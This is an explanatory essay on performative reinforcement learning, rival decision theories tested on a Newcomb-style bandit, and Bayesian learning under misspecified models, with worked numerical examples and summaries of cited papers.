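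*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning is harder because the policy can also affect which states the agent reaches. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no single policy would earn more on average across the environments that the mixture produces. Local stability is a weaker condition that makes the same comparison state by state, but weights each state by how often the agent visits it now rather than how often it would under the alternative policy.

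Mandal proves that an agent can always approach local stability, no matter how abruptly the environment responds. In each round, the agent multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential factor that grows with the action's value and with how often the agent visits the state. After T rounds, the result is a mixture of all the policies used so far, and its distance from local stability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

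His counterexample for global stability is a chain of H steps that the agent must survive to receive any reward. At each step it chooses between two actions. In environment A, action 1 is safe and action 2 is risky, and in environment B the reverse is true. The agent faces whichever environment its policy is less likely to survive.

Suppose there are two steps and the risky action is always fatal. An agent that chooses evenly at each step survives with probability ¼ in both environments. It can face each environment half the time by mixing two versions of this policy, tilted very slightly in opposite directions. Neither action is then better on average at either step, so the mixture is almost exactly locally stable. But a policy of taking action 1 at both steps would always survive in A and never in B, so it would survive half the time on average. The mixture is therefore not globally stable.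 Mandal proves that every other mixture also fails, by at least one sixteenth of the value of certain survival.

This failure is weak evidence that the agent has chosen badly. If it switched to always taking action 1, it would face environment B and die. Once the environment has responded, no single policy gives the agent more than a ¼ chance of surviving, so choosing evenly is performatively optimal. The alternative that makes this policy unstable looks better only because the definition leaves out the environment's response to that alternative.

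Mandal also proves that the agent can get to within about γε_P/(1 − γ)³ of global stability if the transition probabilities for each state and action always stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 9, while the highest possible value is only 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

At best, mixtures therefore solve the problem of abrupt responses only for stability, the less useful of the two goals. In the Newcomb bandit, a mixture whose policies one-box with an average probability of q falls short of global stability by 5q, so the only globally stable mixture always two-boxes.

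### Searching for the optimal policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the full gradient by trying out small changes to the policy. Their algorithm is "zeroth-order", meaning that it uses only the values of policies and no formula for the gradient. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw N random directions in which to change the policy. In each state the changes to the action probabilities add up to zero, so the result is still a policy.
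2. For each direction, deploy the current policy with a small change in that direction, then with the opposite change, and estimate the value of both.
3. Multiply each direction by the difference between its two values, and average the results to estimate the gradient.
4. Move a small part of the way towards the policy that, in each state, nearly always takes the action with the highest entry in the gradient. (This step comes from an optimisation method called Frank-Wolfe.)

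An agent in the Newcomb bandit that one-boxes half the time tries one-boxing with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. These earn 7.55 and 7.45 because the predictor responds to each. The estimated slope is 0.1/0.02 = +5, so the agent one-boxes more. If the predictor had kept expecting 0.5, the probabilities would have earned 7.45 and 7.55, and the estimated slope would have been −5.

Chen and Huang assume that rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the policy and that the agent visits every state often enough. They prove that, if the regularizer is strong enough relative to the environment's response, the algorithm gets within any chosen error ε of the best value of the regularized objective. Under this condition, any policy that no small change would improve is already optimal, so the agent can't get stuck at a worse one. The number of policies the agent must evaluate grows roughly as 1/ε⁴,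 so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations.

Each evaluation can also take a long time. In the Newcomb bandit, the payoff in a single round has a standard deviation of about 5.6 when p is near one half. To measure the difference of 0.1 between the two policies with a standard error of 0.05, the agent would have to use each policy for about 25,000 rounds. Comparing policies that are further apart could take fewer rounds, but in most problems it makes the estimate of the slope less accurate.

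Chen and Huang tested the algorithm in a simulation with 5 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and an entropy bonus with λ = 0.5. The reward for an action was the probability with which the policy took it. A policy that chooses evenly among the actions earns 0.25 per step, while one that always takes the same action in a given state earns 1. Both their algorithm and repeated retraining started from the even policy. That policy is stable because all four actions earn the same reward in the environment it produces, so retraining never left it. Chen and Huang's algorithm found better policies, measured with or without the entropy bonus.

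The test used 1,000 directions in each of 401 iterations, for a total of about 800,000 policy evaluations. The simulation took under two hours on a laptop. The company with the cautious cars gets only one observation per city, so it could not run anywhere near that many evaluations.

The guarantee doesn't apply to this test. It requires that a quantity μ, which increases with λ and decreases with the strength of the environment's response, is not negative. In this test, the positive term in μ is at most 2, and the rewards' response alone subtracts at least 80,000. The algorithm can evidently work well when the guarantee's conditions aren't met, but Chen and Huang's single test can't show how often it will.

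Basu and colleagues calculate the gradient with their formula instead of trying out changed policies. Their algorithm needs fewer deployments because it collects data with only the current policy, but it requires a differentiable model of how the rewards and transitions depend on the policy. In the Newcomb bandit, the agent would have to know that the chance of a full box rises with p before it could calculate the +10. In Basu and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm earned more reward than two methods that search for stable policies.

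They say their algorithm converges to performatively optimal policies, but the bound they state for a standard class of problems allows an error of ε + 1/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy has a value between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so even the worst policy satisfies this bound. The evidence that the algorithm finds good policies is therefore mainly experimental.

### Predicting a policy's value from its description

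An agent could need fewer deployments if it learned a function that predicts a policy's value from a description of the policy. Harb, Schaul, Precup and Bacon built such a function in *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020). They ran each policy on a small set of artificial states and used its action probabilities there as a fingerprint. They did not use the policy network's weights as the description because there are many of them and different weights can produce the same behaviour. A second network learned to predict a policy's total reward from its fingerprint. They then followed the gradient of that prediction to obtain policies that did better than those in the training data, without further interaction with the environment.

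In *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber fed the policy's weights directly into the value function. They also learned versions that predict the value of a particular state or action under a given policy. Later work by Faccio and others returned to fingerprints and learned which few states are most informative about a policy.

This research was meant to reuse experience across policies in ordinary, fixed environments. But a network that learns from pairs of a policy and its total reward would also learn how the environment's response affects that reward, because each policy earned its reward in the environment it produced. In the Newcomb bandit, policies that one-box with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 earn 6, 7.5 and 9. A straight line through these points correctly predicts 10 for always one-boxing, which the agent has never tried.

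This advantage disappears if the learner breaks old episodes into single steps and uses them to evaluate a new policy, as methods that learn action values often do. The reward in each step reflects the environment's response to the old policy. Even if the value function takes the policy as an input, this training still treats the reward for an action as independent of the policy.

### Abrupt responses and strong regularizers

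Comparing similar policies can mislead an agent if the environment responds abruptly. Suppose the predictor in the Newcomb bandit fills the opaque box if p is at least 0.9 and otherwise leaves it empty. The policy earns 5(1 − p) below 0.9 and 15 − 5p from 0.9 upwards. The best policy one-boxes with probability 0.9 and earns 10.5, but the slope of the earnings is −5 everywhere except at the jump. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 and compares 0.49 with 0.51 will therefore learn to two-box, even though it lets the predictor respond to each policy it tries. It has to try policies much further away to find the better one.

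*Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) notes that such jumps are common when people choose their best response to a policy. It also argues that estimates based on small changes are unreliable when the data have many dimensions. Its method learns a smooth model of how people respond, and in simulations it converged even when the true response had jumps. However, a smooth model would help the agent that starts at 0.5 only if the data included policies from both sides of the jump.

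An agent with a complete model of how others respond can still find it hard to compute its best policy. Mandal and colleagues cite a proof that computing the best policy for a leader to commit to is NP-hard in games with many states, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

A strong regularizer creates a different problem by changing which policy is best. Chen and Huang's condition requires a weight λ of about 57 in the Newcomb bandit with γ close to zero. At that weight, the optimal policy one-boxes with probability 0.52. The bandit doesn't need such a strong regularizer, since its value rises steadily with p and an agent that follows the true slope will reach p = 1 anyway.

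A regularizer does help in the coordination game, where the agent and an opponent who follows the same policy each get 2 for both choosing a and 1 for both choosing b. If the agent chooses a with probability x, its policy earns 2x² + (1 − x)². This has one peak at x = 1 and a lower one at x = 0, and an agent that starts below x = 1/3 climbs to the lower peak. Following the true gradient is no better here than value learning, which also goes wrong below 1/3. A modest entropy bonus removes the lower peak at almost no cost, but a strong one costs the agent much of its pay:

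| Weight λ of the entropy bonus | Number of peaks | Probability of a in the best policy | Average pay, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.997 | 1.99 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 8.9 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

A regularization weight of 0.7 is enough to leave a single peak, but Chen and Huang's condition requires about 8.9. With a weight of 8.9, the agent is certain to find the best policy for the regularized problem, but it earns 0.79, less than the 1 it would have earned by climbing to the lower peak without a regularizer.

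## What do the rival decision theories recommend?

An agent could know everything about the Newcomb bandit, including both payoff formulas and the predictor's rule, and still not know which action to choose. To compare one-boxing with two-boxing, it must decide whether to suppose that the predictor's expectation changes with its choice. If the expectation stays the same, two-boxing is worth 5 more, but if it changes with the choice, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. Both calculations are correct, and a decision theory specifies which one the agent should act on.

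Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, explain why the usual decision theory, Savage's, doesn't settle what an embedded agent should do. In Savage's theory, each action a comes with a probability distribution P_a over outcomes, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. This works well for an agent that is separate from its environment. When the agent is part of its environment, a hidden fact may influence both its action and its reward. The action then affects the outcome and is also evidence about the hidden fact, and Savage's theory doesn't specify whether P_a should reflect that evidence.

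### Four ways to value an option

Let s be the hidden state, which here is whether the opaque box is full, and let u(s, a) be the payoff for action a in that state. Causal and evidential decision theory choose the action with the highest value on these formulas:

Causal: Σₛ P(s) · u(s, a)

Evidential: Σₛ P(s | a) · u(s, a)

The causal formula uses the same probability of a full box for both actions. If that probability is c, one-boxing is worth 10c and two-boxing 5 + 10c, so a causal agent two-boxes whatever c is.

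The evidential formula conditions on the action, so its recommendation depends on what the agent would learn about its policy from that action. If the agent is sure that it either always one-boxes or always two-boxes, then one-boxing means the box is full and two-boxing means it is empty. One-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing 5, so the agent one-boxes. But an agent that already knows its exact p learns nothing from an action drawn at random. The box is full with probability p either way, and two-boxing is again better by 5. An agent that thinks its p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 puts the chance of a full box at 0.82 if it one-boxes and 0.18 if it two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth 8.2 and two-boxing 6.8, so this agent one-boxes.

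MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add the policy itself to the causal model. In their graphs, every variable has a mechanism that sets its probabilities. The mechanism behind the agent's action is its policy, and the mechanism behind the prediction depends on that policy. Let do(x) mean setting x from outside, which cuts its links to whatever normally causes it, and let o be what the agent has observed. The expected utilities are then:

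Causal: E[ U | do(a), o ]

Evidential: E[ U | a, o ]

Functional: E[ U | do(π) ]

The prediction depends on the policy, so setting the policy changes it, but setting only the action from outside does not. Functional decision theory considers the effects of setting the policy, so it ranks policies in the Newcomb bandit by 5 + 5p and chooses p = 1.

Ratificationism accepts only ratifiable policies. In this notation, every action that a policy π takes must have the highest value of

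Σₛ P(s | π) · u(s, a)

| Theory | Chance that the opaque box is full | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | c, whatever the agent does | 10c | 5 + 10c | Two-box |
| Evidential, if the action reveals a deterministic policy | 1 given one-boxing, 0 given two-boxing | 10 | 5 | One-box |
| Functional | p, which the agent sets | 10 if it always one-boxes | 5 if it always two-boxes | One-box |
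| Ratificationist | 1 after deciding to one-box, 0 after deciding to two-box | 10 or 0 | 15 or 5 | Two-box |

Causal decision theory and ratificationism agree here but can differ elsewhere. In Death in Damascus, a causal agent that thinks Death is 70% likely to be in Damascus values fleeing to Aleppo at 7 and staying at 3, so it flees. But once it has decided to flee, it should expect Death in Aleppo. Ratificationism rules out that decision and allows only choosing between the two cities at random with equal probability.

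### Parasites and twins

Evidential decision theory does badly in what Everitt and colleagues call the toxoplasmosis problem. Half of all agents have a parasite that lowers their utility by 10 and makes them fond of cats. Petting a kitten raises utility by 1. Infected agents pet it 80% of the time, and healthy ones 20% of the time. An agent that pets the kitten should therefore put its chance of infection at 80%. This gives petting an evidential value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, while not petting has a value of 0.2 × (−10) = −2. The evidential agent does not pet the kitten, even though abstaining does not prevent infection.

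A causal agent assigns a 50% chance of infection whichever action it takes. It values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, so it pets the kitten. Functional decision theory also recommends petting, because no policy towards kittens changes who has the parasite.

In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program, a causal agent defects, because its action doesn't cause its twin's. Evidential and functional decision theory both recommend cooperating. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the functional answer relies on an unusual notion of causation. Changing a program's policy could mean altering one installed copy, which would leave the twin unchanged, or supposing that the shared source code behaves differently wherever it runs, which would change both copies. Functional decision theory uses the second, "logical" interpretation. In Newcomb's problem both interpretations give the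 same answer, so a causal agent that chose policies instead of actions would one-box, but it would still defect against its twin.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises a related doubt about causal decision theory. The theory needs a causal graph in which the agent's action is a single, separate node. This simplification may be useful in practice, but it isn't clear that it identifies the best action.

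### Actions the agent knows it won't take

An embedded agent can know enough about itself to be certain that it won't take a particular action. Evaluating that action with the evidential formula then requires dividing zero by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse difficulty for agents that reason by logical proof. In their five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about the outcome of each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

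The agent would take the $5 if it had a proof of the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which the agent can prove this is itself provable. An agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5.

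Adding uncertainty about the agent's own action doesn't always help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is confident it will go left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would then be malfunctioning, and it goes left for this reason alone. The agent's estimate for going right is useless even though every action has a positive probability.

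### Choices in sequence

Most agents act more than once. Everitt and colleagues extend causal and evidential decision theory to an agent that alternates between taking an action and receiving a percept, which is an observation with a payoff attached. The agent has a fixed lifetime and considers only plans that it would still want to follow at every later step. Let h be the history so far. The theories differ in the probability they use for the next percept e:

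Causal: P(e | h, do(a))

Action-evidential: P(e | h, a)

Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, the agent's plan for all later steps)

There is only one causal version, because intervening on the whole policy gives the same probability as intervening on the next action. The probabilities match because a later action that someone sets from outside is no evidence about an earlier percept.

The two evidential theories recommend different actions in a sequential version of the toxoplasmosis problem. The agent can first pay 4 to see a doctor, who removes any parasite. If it skips the doctor, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected agent meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill at once and loses 10. An infected agent that meets a kitten also loses 10, but only after choosing whether to pet it. Both kinds of evidential agent would leave the kitten alone. They would then put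 their chance of infection at 1/21, which gives an expected loss of about 0.48.

The two agents disagree about whether to see the doctor. An action-evidential agent starts with a 50% chance of infection, so if it skips the doctor, its chance of falling ill at once is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Skipping is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48), or about −4.3, so the agent sees the doctor, which is worth −4. A policy-evidential agent also counts its plan not to pet kittens as evidence that it is healthy. This lowers its estimated chance of falling ill at once to 10/31, or about 0.32, and makes skipping worth about −3.5. It therefore skips the doctor, even though its plan has not reduced its risk.

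The size of this effect depends on how the model treats an agent that falls ill at once. Such an agent still takes a second action, which has no effect, and the model gives each option a probability of one half. Only half of these cases therefore match the agent's plan, which makes illness look less likely. If all of them matched, the chance of falling ill at once would be 20/41, skipping would be worth −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. A plan not to pet is poor evidence of health here, because most infected agents never meet a kitten and so never get the chance to break the plan. It would be better evidence if healthy and infected agents met kittens equally often.

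### Which theory does a learner follow?

A learner can come to act on one of these theories without being programmed to. The learners in Bell and colleagues' theorem estimate what each action earns under the current policy, so they can settle only on ratifiable choices. Albert and Heiner (2001) and Oesterheld (2018) studied learners that instead value what they choose as a whole, which converge to evidential choices. In the Newcomb bandit, such a learner compares always one-boxing with always two-boxing and learns to one-box, without needing to know that there is a predictor.

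Some learners fall between the two. The earlier ε-greedy learner had plain averages of 8.2 for one-boxing and 6.8 for two-boxing after favouring each action half the time. These averages equal the evidential values for an agent that thinks its p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Because the learner pools data from different policies, its actions are evidence about which policy it was following. A learner that quickly discards old data loses that evidence and estimates that two-boxing is better by 5.

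According to MacDermott and colleagues, an experimenter can estimate evidential values by watching similar agents make the same decision and recording what they get. They say that estimating causal values requires assigning actions at random, in a way that a predictor could not have foreseen. The trial of cautious cars measured causal values in this way. Comparing cities with different fleets would have measured the value of whole policies.

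Demski and Garrabrant give a similar warning about exploration, with the example of an applicant for a security guard job. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who won't steal. Stealing may benefit the applicant as a rare random experiment, because the interviewer can't predict it or doesn't think a single lapse is worth punishing. But an applicant that stole as a regular practice wouldn't get the job. An agent that learned about stealing only from its random experiments would therefore overestimate its value.

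A learner can also avoid the evidential mistake about kittens by learning from its own experience. If it decides at random whether to pet, infection is equally common whether or not it pets, and it observes that petting earns 1 more. The evidential agent went wrong because it modeled its choice as a symptom of the parasite.

### Is ratifiability a requirement of rationality?

The case for requiring ratifiable choices is that other choices are unstable. An agent that has decided to one-box expects a full box, and by its own estimate it could then gain 5 by taking both boxes. If it can reconsider before acting, and always acts on its latest estimate, it won't carry out its decision, so it can't consistently expect to one-box.

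However, a ratifiable policy can be a poor one, as in the Newcomb bandit and loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. Ratifiability also does not always settle what to do. The coordination game has three ratifiable policies, so the agent needs another rule to pick the best. When Death responds abruptly in Death in Damascus, no policy is ratifiable, and a strict ratificationist would have to call every policy irrational, even the best one.

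The argument from instability also assumes that the agent can't commit to a policy. If a developer fixes a program's policy at p = 1, the program one-boxes however much it estimates two-boxing would earn. Ratifiability therefore describes which policies an agent can stick to if it keeps re-optimising. An agent that can commit to a policy has less reason to choose a ratifiable one.

### The contents of the boxes are already settled

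Defenders of two-boxing have to explain why the choice they consider rational leaves people poorer. Many philosophers think such an explanation exists. In a 2009 survey cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

Causal decision theorists argue that the one-boxer is richer because the predictor gave it better options. In the Newcomb bandit, an agent that always one-boxes faces a full box, so it takes 10 when it could have had 15. An agent that always two-boxes faces an empty box, so it takes 5 when it could have had 0. Each chooses between two sums that are already settled, and only the two-boxer takes the larger one. Paying people to reason badly would likewise make bad reasoners rich without making their reasoning good.

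Causal decision theory can also recommend one-boxing if the agent chooses its policy before the prediction, because that choice causes the prediction. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that can pay $300,000, before the prediction, for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. With the original stakes, a causal agent that gives the opaque box an even chance of being full expects $501,000 without the contract and $700,000 with it, so it signs and then one-boxes. An evidential agent doesn't need the contract, because it one-boxes anyway and expects $990,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate.

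Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that it is rational to take both boxes when the predictor is of a kind that could exist today. Such predictors use statistical patterns, perhaps in people's ages, course grades or birthplaces. They need not be very accurate, since with the original stakes evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing whenever accuracy is above 50.05%. Neal's reason is that participants have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and nothing they think can change the contents. Some philosophers hold that a participant has in effect decided before the prediction, even without having considered the question. Neal replies that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion.

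Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, judges a decision theory by how much people would earn on average if an intervention, such as education, got the whole population to follow it. Sjölander proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory by this measure if people's models are accurate and the theory affects their payoffs only through the action it leads them to take.

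Newcomb's problem can violate the condition about payoffs, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if people follow causal instead of evidential decision theory. Causal agents gain x by taking the extra box but lose Δz on average because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty more often. They do better exactly when

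Δ < x/z

A predictor that relies on age and education may be accurate, but teaching people a different decision theory would not change its predictions, so Δ = 0 and causal decision theory does better. If the predictions follow the theory completely, Δ = 1 and evidential decision theory does better. In the Newcomb bandit, the threshold x/z is one half, as it is for a predictor that reads the policy only some of the time. One-boxing is therefore the better policy only if the predictor responds to how the agent decides, and a correlation between choices and predictions is not enough.

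Sjölander extends the analysis to agents that randomise. Suppose an agent two-boxes with probability t and the predictor expects two-boxing with probability t². With the payoffs of the Newcomb bandit, the agent earns 5t + 10(1 − t²). This is highest at t = ¼, where the agent earns about 10.6, more than the 10 from always one-boxing.

A causalist can accept all this and still two-box. Sjölander's measure compares theories that people might adopt before they meet the predictor, and causalists already agree that one-boxing is the better policy to adopt then. They reject it only as a choice made in front of the boxes. But the policy and the choice are hard to separate for a program, because its choice in front of the boxes follows from the code that the predictor has read. A developer who wants the program to earn 10 has to write code that one-boxes at that point.

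Neal recommends one-boxing when the predictor is nearly perfect, and argues that causal decision theory agrees. On Neal's account, a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends on how a mind works and not on what it is made of, as functionalism holds, the simulation is conscious and can't tell that it is a simulation. A participant must then allow for the possibility that they are the simulation, in which case choosing one box causes the predictor to fill it.

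Suppose an agent in the Newcomb bandit thinks it is the simulation with probability h and cares only about what the real agent earns. One-boxing raises those earnings by 10 if the agent is the simulation and lowers them by 5 if it is real, so one-boxing is better if 10h > 5(1 − h), or h > 1/3. With one simulation and one real agent, h = 1/2 seems natural, so a causal agent would one-box.

This argument fits the Newcomb bandit well. A predictor could produce the bandit's exact payoffs by running a copy of the program once and filling the box if the copy one-boxes, which happens with probability p. But a value learner would still learn to two-box, because it records rewards only from real rounds. And if the predictor works out p by analysing the code without running it, the argument gives a causal agent no reason to one-box.

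### Transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. In the variant MacDermott and colleagues use, a predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing the million there. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend two-boxing, because the agent already knows the contents and its action is no further evidence about them. Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing because its formula leaves out what the agent has observed. MacDermott and colleagues call this property updatelessness and attribute the one-boxing here to it, not to the logical view of causation.

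With the payoffs of the Newcomb bandit, suppose an agent that sees a full box one-boxes with probability r, and the predictor fills the box with probability r. If the box is empty, the agent takes both boxes and gets 5. On average it earns

r · [10r + 15(1 − r)] + (1 − r) · 5 = 5 + 10r − 5r²

This rises from 5 at r = 0 to 10 at r = 1, so the best policy is to always one-box on seeing a full box. But an agent that follows this policy turns down a visible extra 5 every time.

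Everitt and colleagues consider a case where the agent can look into the opaque box for free before choosing. Evidential agents would prefer not to look. An action-evidential agent knows that it would two-box after looking. It expects $501,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it one-boxes without looking, so it would pay up to $489,000 not to look. A causal agent doesn't mind looking, because it will two-box anyway.

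Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show why an agent might stick to a policy after seeing evidence that seems to defeat its purpose. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability q that the card is high, and Alice loses q² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. If her policy is to show low cards, she loses nothing when she draws one, but Bob infers that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always answers one half and she loses only 25 cents.

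Updateless decision theory tells an agent to do what its earlier self would have committed to before seeing anything. Alice therefore hides her low card and loses 25 cents she could have saved. An obvious objection is that secrecy is meant to protect a high card, and Alice can see that she doesn't have one. If she plays only once, she is paying to help a version of herself that never existed. The same objection applies to the car that refuses to give way after another car has cut in, since the refusal was supposed to prevent the other car from cutting in.

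The reply is that Bob responds to Alice's whole policy, so she can't keep high cards secret if she would show low ones. This gives a developer a strong reason to make a program updateless if it will play many rounds, because some of its cards will be high. The argument is less persuasive for an agent that will play only once and has already seen its card.

As Demski and Garrabrant note, updateless choice also makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. A Bayesian agent can do this if its prior includes every possibility. But an embedded agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all of its decisions in advance.

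## What happens when the agent's model is misspecified?

That limit matters for every theory above, because each starts from probabilities that come from the agent's model of the world, such as the chance that the opaque box is full. The usual guarantees for learning a model assume realizability, meaning that the agent's prior gives the true environment at least some probability. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons to doubt that an embedded agent's prior does this: the world is larger than the agent, and it contains the agent's own reasoning.

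### Size and self-reference

The argument from size is that a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent. That self-model would be as big as the agent, which would leave the agent no room to model anything else.

An agent that can't store the world in full detail may still have a true hypothesis about it. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that a small agent could know the true physics and starting conditions of its world but work out only roughly what follows from them. Such an agent would still have trouble learning, because Bayesian updating requires the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, which the agent couldn't calculate.

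Many agents also don't need a model of everything. In the Newcomb bandit, an agent only needs to model how the chance of a full box depends on its policy to predict its reward. The argument from size is therefore strong for an agent that must cope with an open-ended world, but much weaker for one with a narrow task.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the argument from self-reference with a map of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and then deliberately build the road along a different route. A bigger map would also be wrong, because the builders will avoid whatever route it shows. Where this argument applies, it is stronger than the argument from size, since no true map exists for the agent to store. But it applies only if the world responds to the agent's model in a way that contradicts it.

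A map that gives probabilities can often be correct even when the builders respond to it. Suppose it gives a probability q that the road will turn left, and the builders then turn left with probability 1 − q. The map is correct if q = ½. But if the builders instead turn left exactly when q is below ½, no value of q is correct. When agents predict one another, the condition that corresponds to realizability is harder to satisfy. Game theorists call it a grain of truth.

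### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two possible values for the chance of heads, 0.2 and 0.6. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.6, and each tail halves them. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by 1.5, so 50 of each multiply them by 1.5^50, or about 640 million.

The agent is now almost certain that the chance of heads is 0.6. It will pay 0.55 for a bet that returns 1 on heads, although the bet is worth only 0.5, so it loses 0.05 per bet on average. More data doesn't help, because every further balanced run increases its confidence. After 1,000 tosses it has seen about 500 heads, while its favoured hypothesis predicts 600, an error of more than six standard deviations. The agent still favours 0.6 because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and 0.2 fits the data even worse.

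A theorem that Berk published in 1966 covers the general case. In plain terms, with enough data a Bayesian agent puts almost all of its probability on the hypotheses closest to the truth, whether or not any of them is true. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over true outcomes of

ln(true probability / probability under the hypothesis)

For the fair coin, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.02 for the hypothesis of 0.6 and 0.22 for the hypothesis of 0.2. The log odds in favor of 0.6 grow by the difference, about 0.20, per toss on average, which gives the 20 in e^20 after 100 tosses. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) proves a version of the theorem in which the probability of worse-fitting hypotheses shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on this difference.

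If two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the agent may never settle on one. Esponda and Pouzo use Berk's example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. If the agent starts with even odds, ten more heads than tails brings them to about 59,000 to 1. Heads and tails each repeatedly get ahead by arbitrarily large margins, so the agent never stops switching between near certainty in one hypothesis and in the other.

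Bayesian updating keeps one guarantee without realizability. A forecaster can be scored by adding up −ln of the probability it gave to each actual outcome, with lower scores being better. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian agent's total exceeds that of any hypothesis it considers by at most ln(1/p), where p is the hypothesis's prior probability. With two equally likely hypotheses, this bound is 0.69 for any number of tosses. The agent therefore predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be poor. The guarantee also covers only predictions. Even for AIXI, known proofs that the agent acts well assume realizability.

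A learner that broke Bayes' rule could do better with the coin. If it kept a probability of ¾ on the 0.6 hypothesis and ¼ on the 0.2 hypothesis, its forecast would be 0.5. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows more generally that some non-Bayesian updating can outperform Bayesian updating when the model is wrong.

### Pooled data in the Newcomb bandit

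The coin behaves the same way whatever the agent does, but in the Newcomb bandit the agent's policy affects the data it learns from. An agent that assumes a fixed average reward for each action has a misspecified model, because the true averages, 10p for one-boxing and 5 + 10p for two-boxing, change with its probability p of one-boxing. Suppose it has spent 1,000 rounds at p = 0.9 and another 1,000 at p = 0.1.

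| Policy | One-boxing rounds | Average pay | Two-boxing rounds | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 900 | 9 | 100 | 14 |
| p = 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 900 | 6 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 8.2 | 1,000 | 6.8 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more under each policy but 1.4 less in the pooled data, an example of Simpson's paradox. The reversal happens because nine tenths of the one-boxing rounds come from the period when the opaque box was usually full, while nine tenths of the two-boxing rounds come from the period when it was usually empty.

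The pooled averages happen to favour one-boxing, the action that the better policy takes. But like the earlier ε-greedy learner that kept plain averages, the agent will favour one-boxing only until two-boxing has the higher average again. When the agent acts on its belief that one-boxing pays more, it produces evidence against that belief.

Another wrong model leads the agent to prefer two-boxing instead of one-boxing, given the same data. Suppose the agent assumes that the opaque box is full with some fixed probability, whichever action it takes. The box was full in half of the 2,000 rounds, so the agent values one-boxing at 5 and two-boxing at 10. Both models leave out the policy but lead to opposite choices, so knowing that an agent's model is misspecified is not enough to predict which mistake it will make.

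### Beliefs that fit only the agent's own data

Berk's theorem takes the data as given. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the idea to agents whose actions affect what they observe. An agent's strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

- The strategy is optimal given the belief.
- The belief puts all of its probability on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, where each action counts in proportion to how often the strategy takes it.

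In a game, every player needs such a belief. An action that a player never takes has zero weight, so its data do not limit what the player can believe about it. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game they consider has at least one such equilibrium, and that if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind.

In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. On average it would sell 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, which the monopolist has ruled out.

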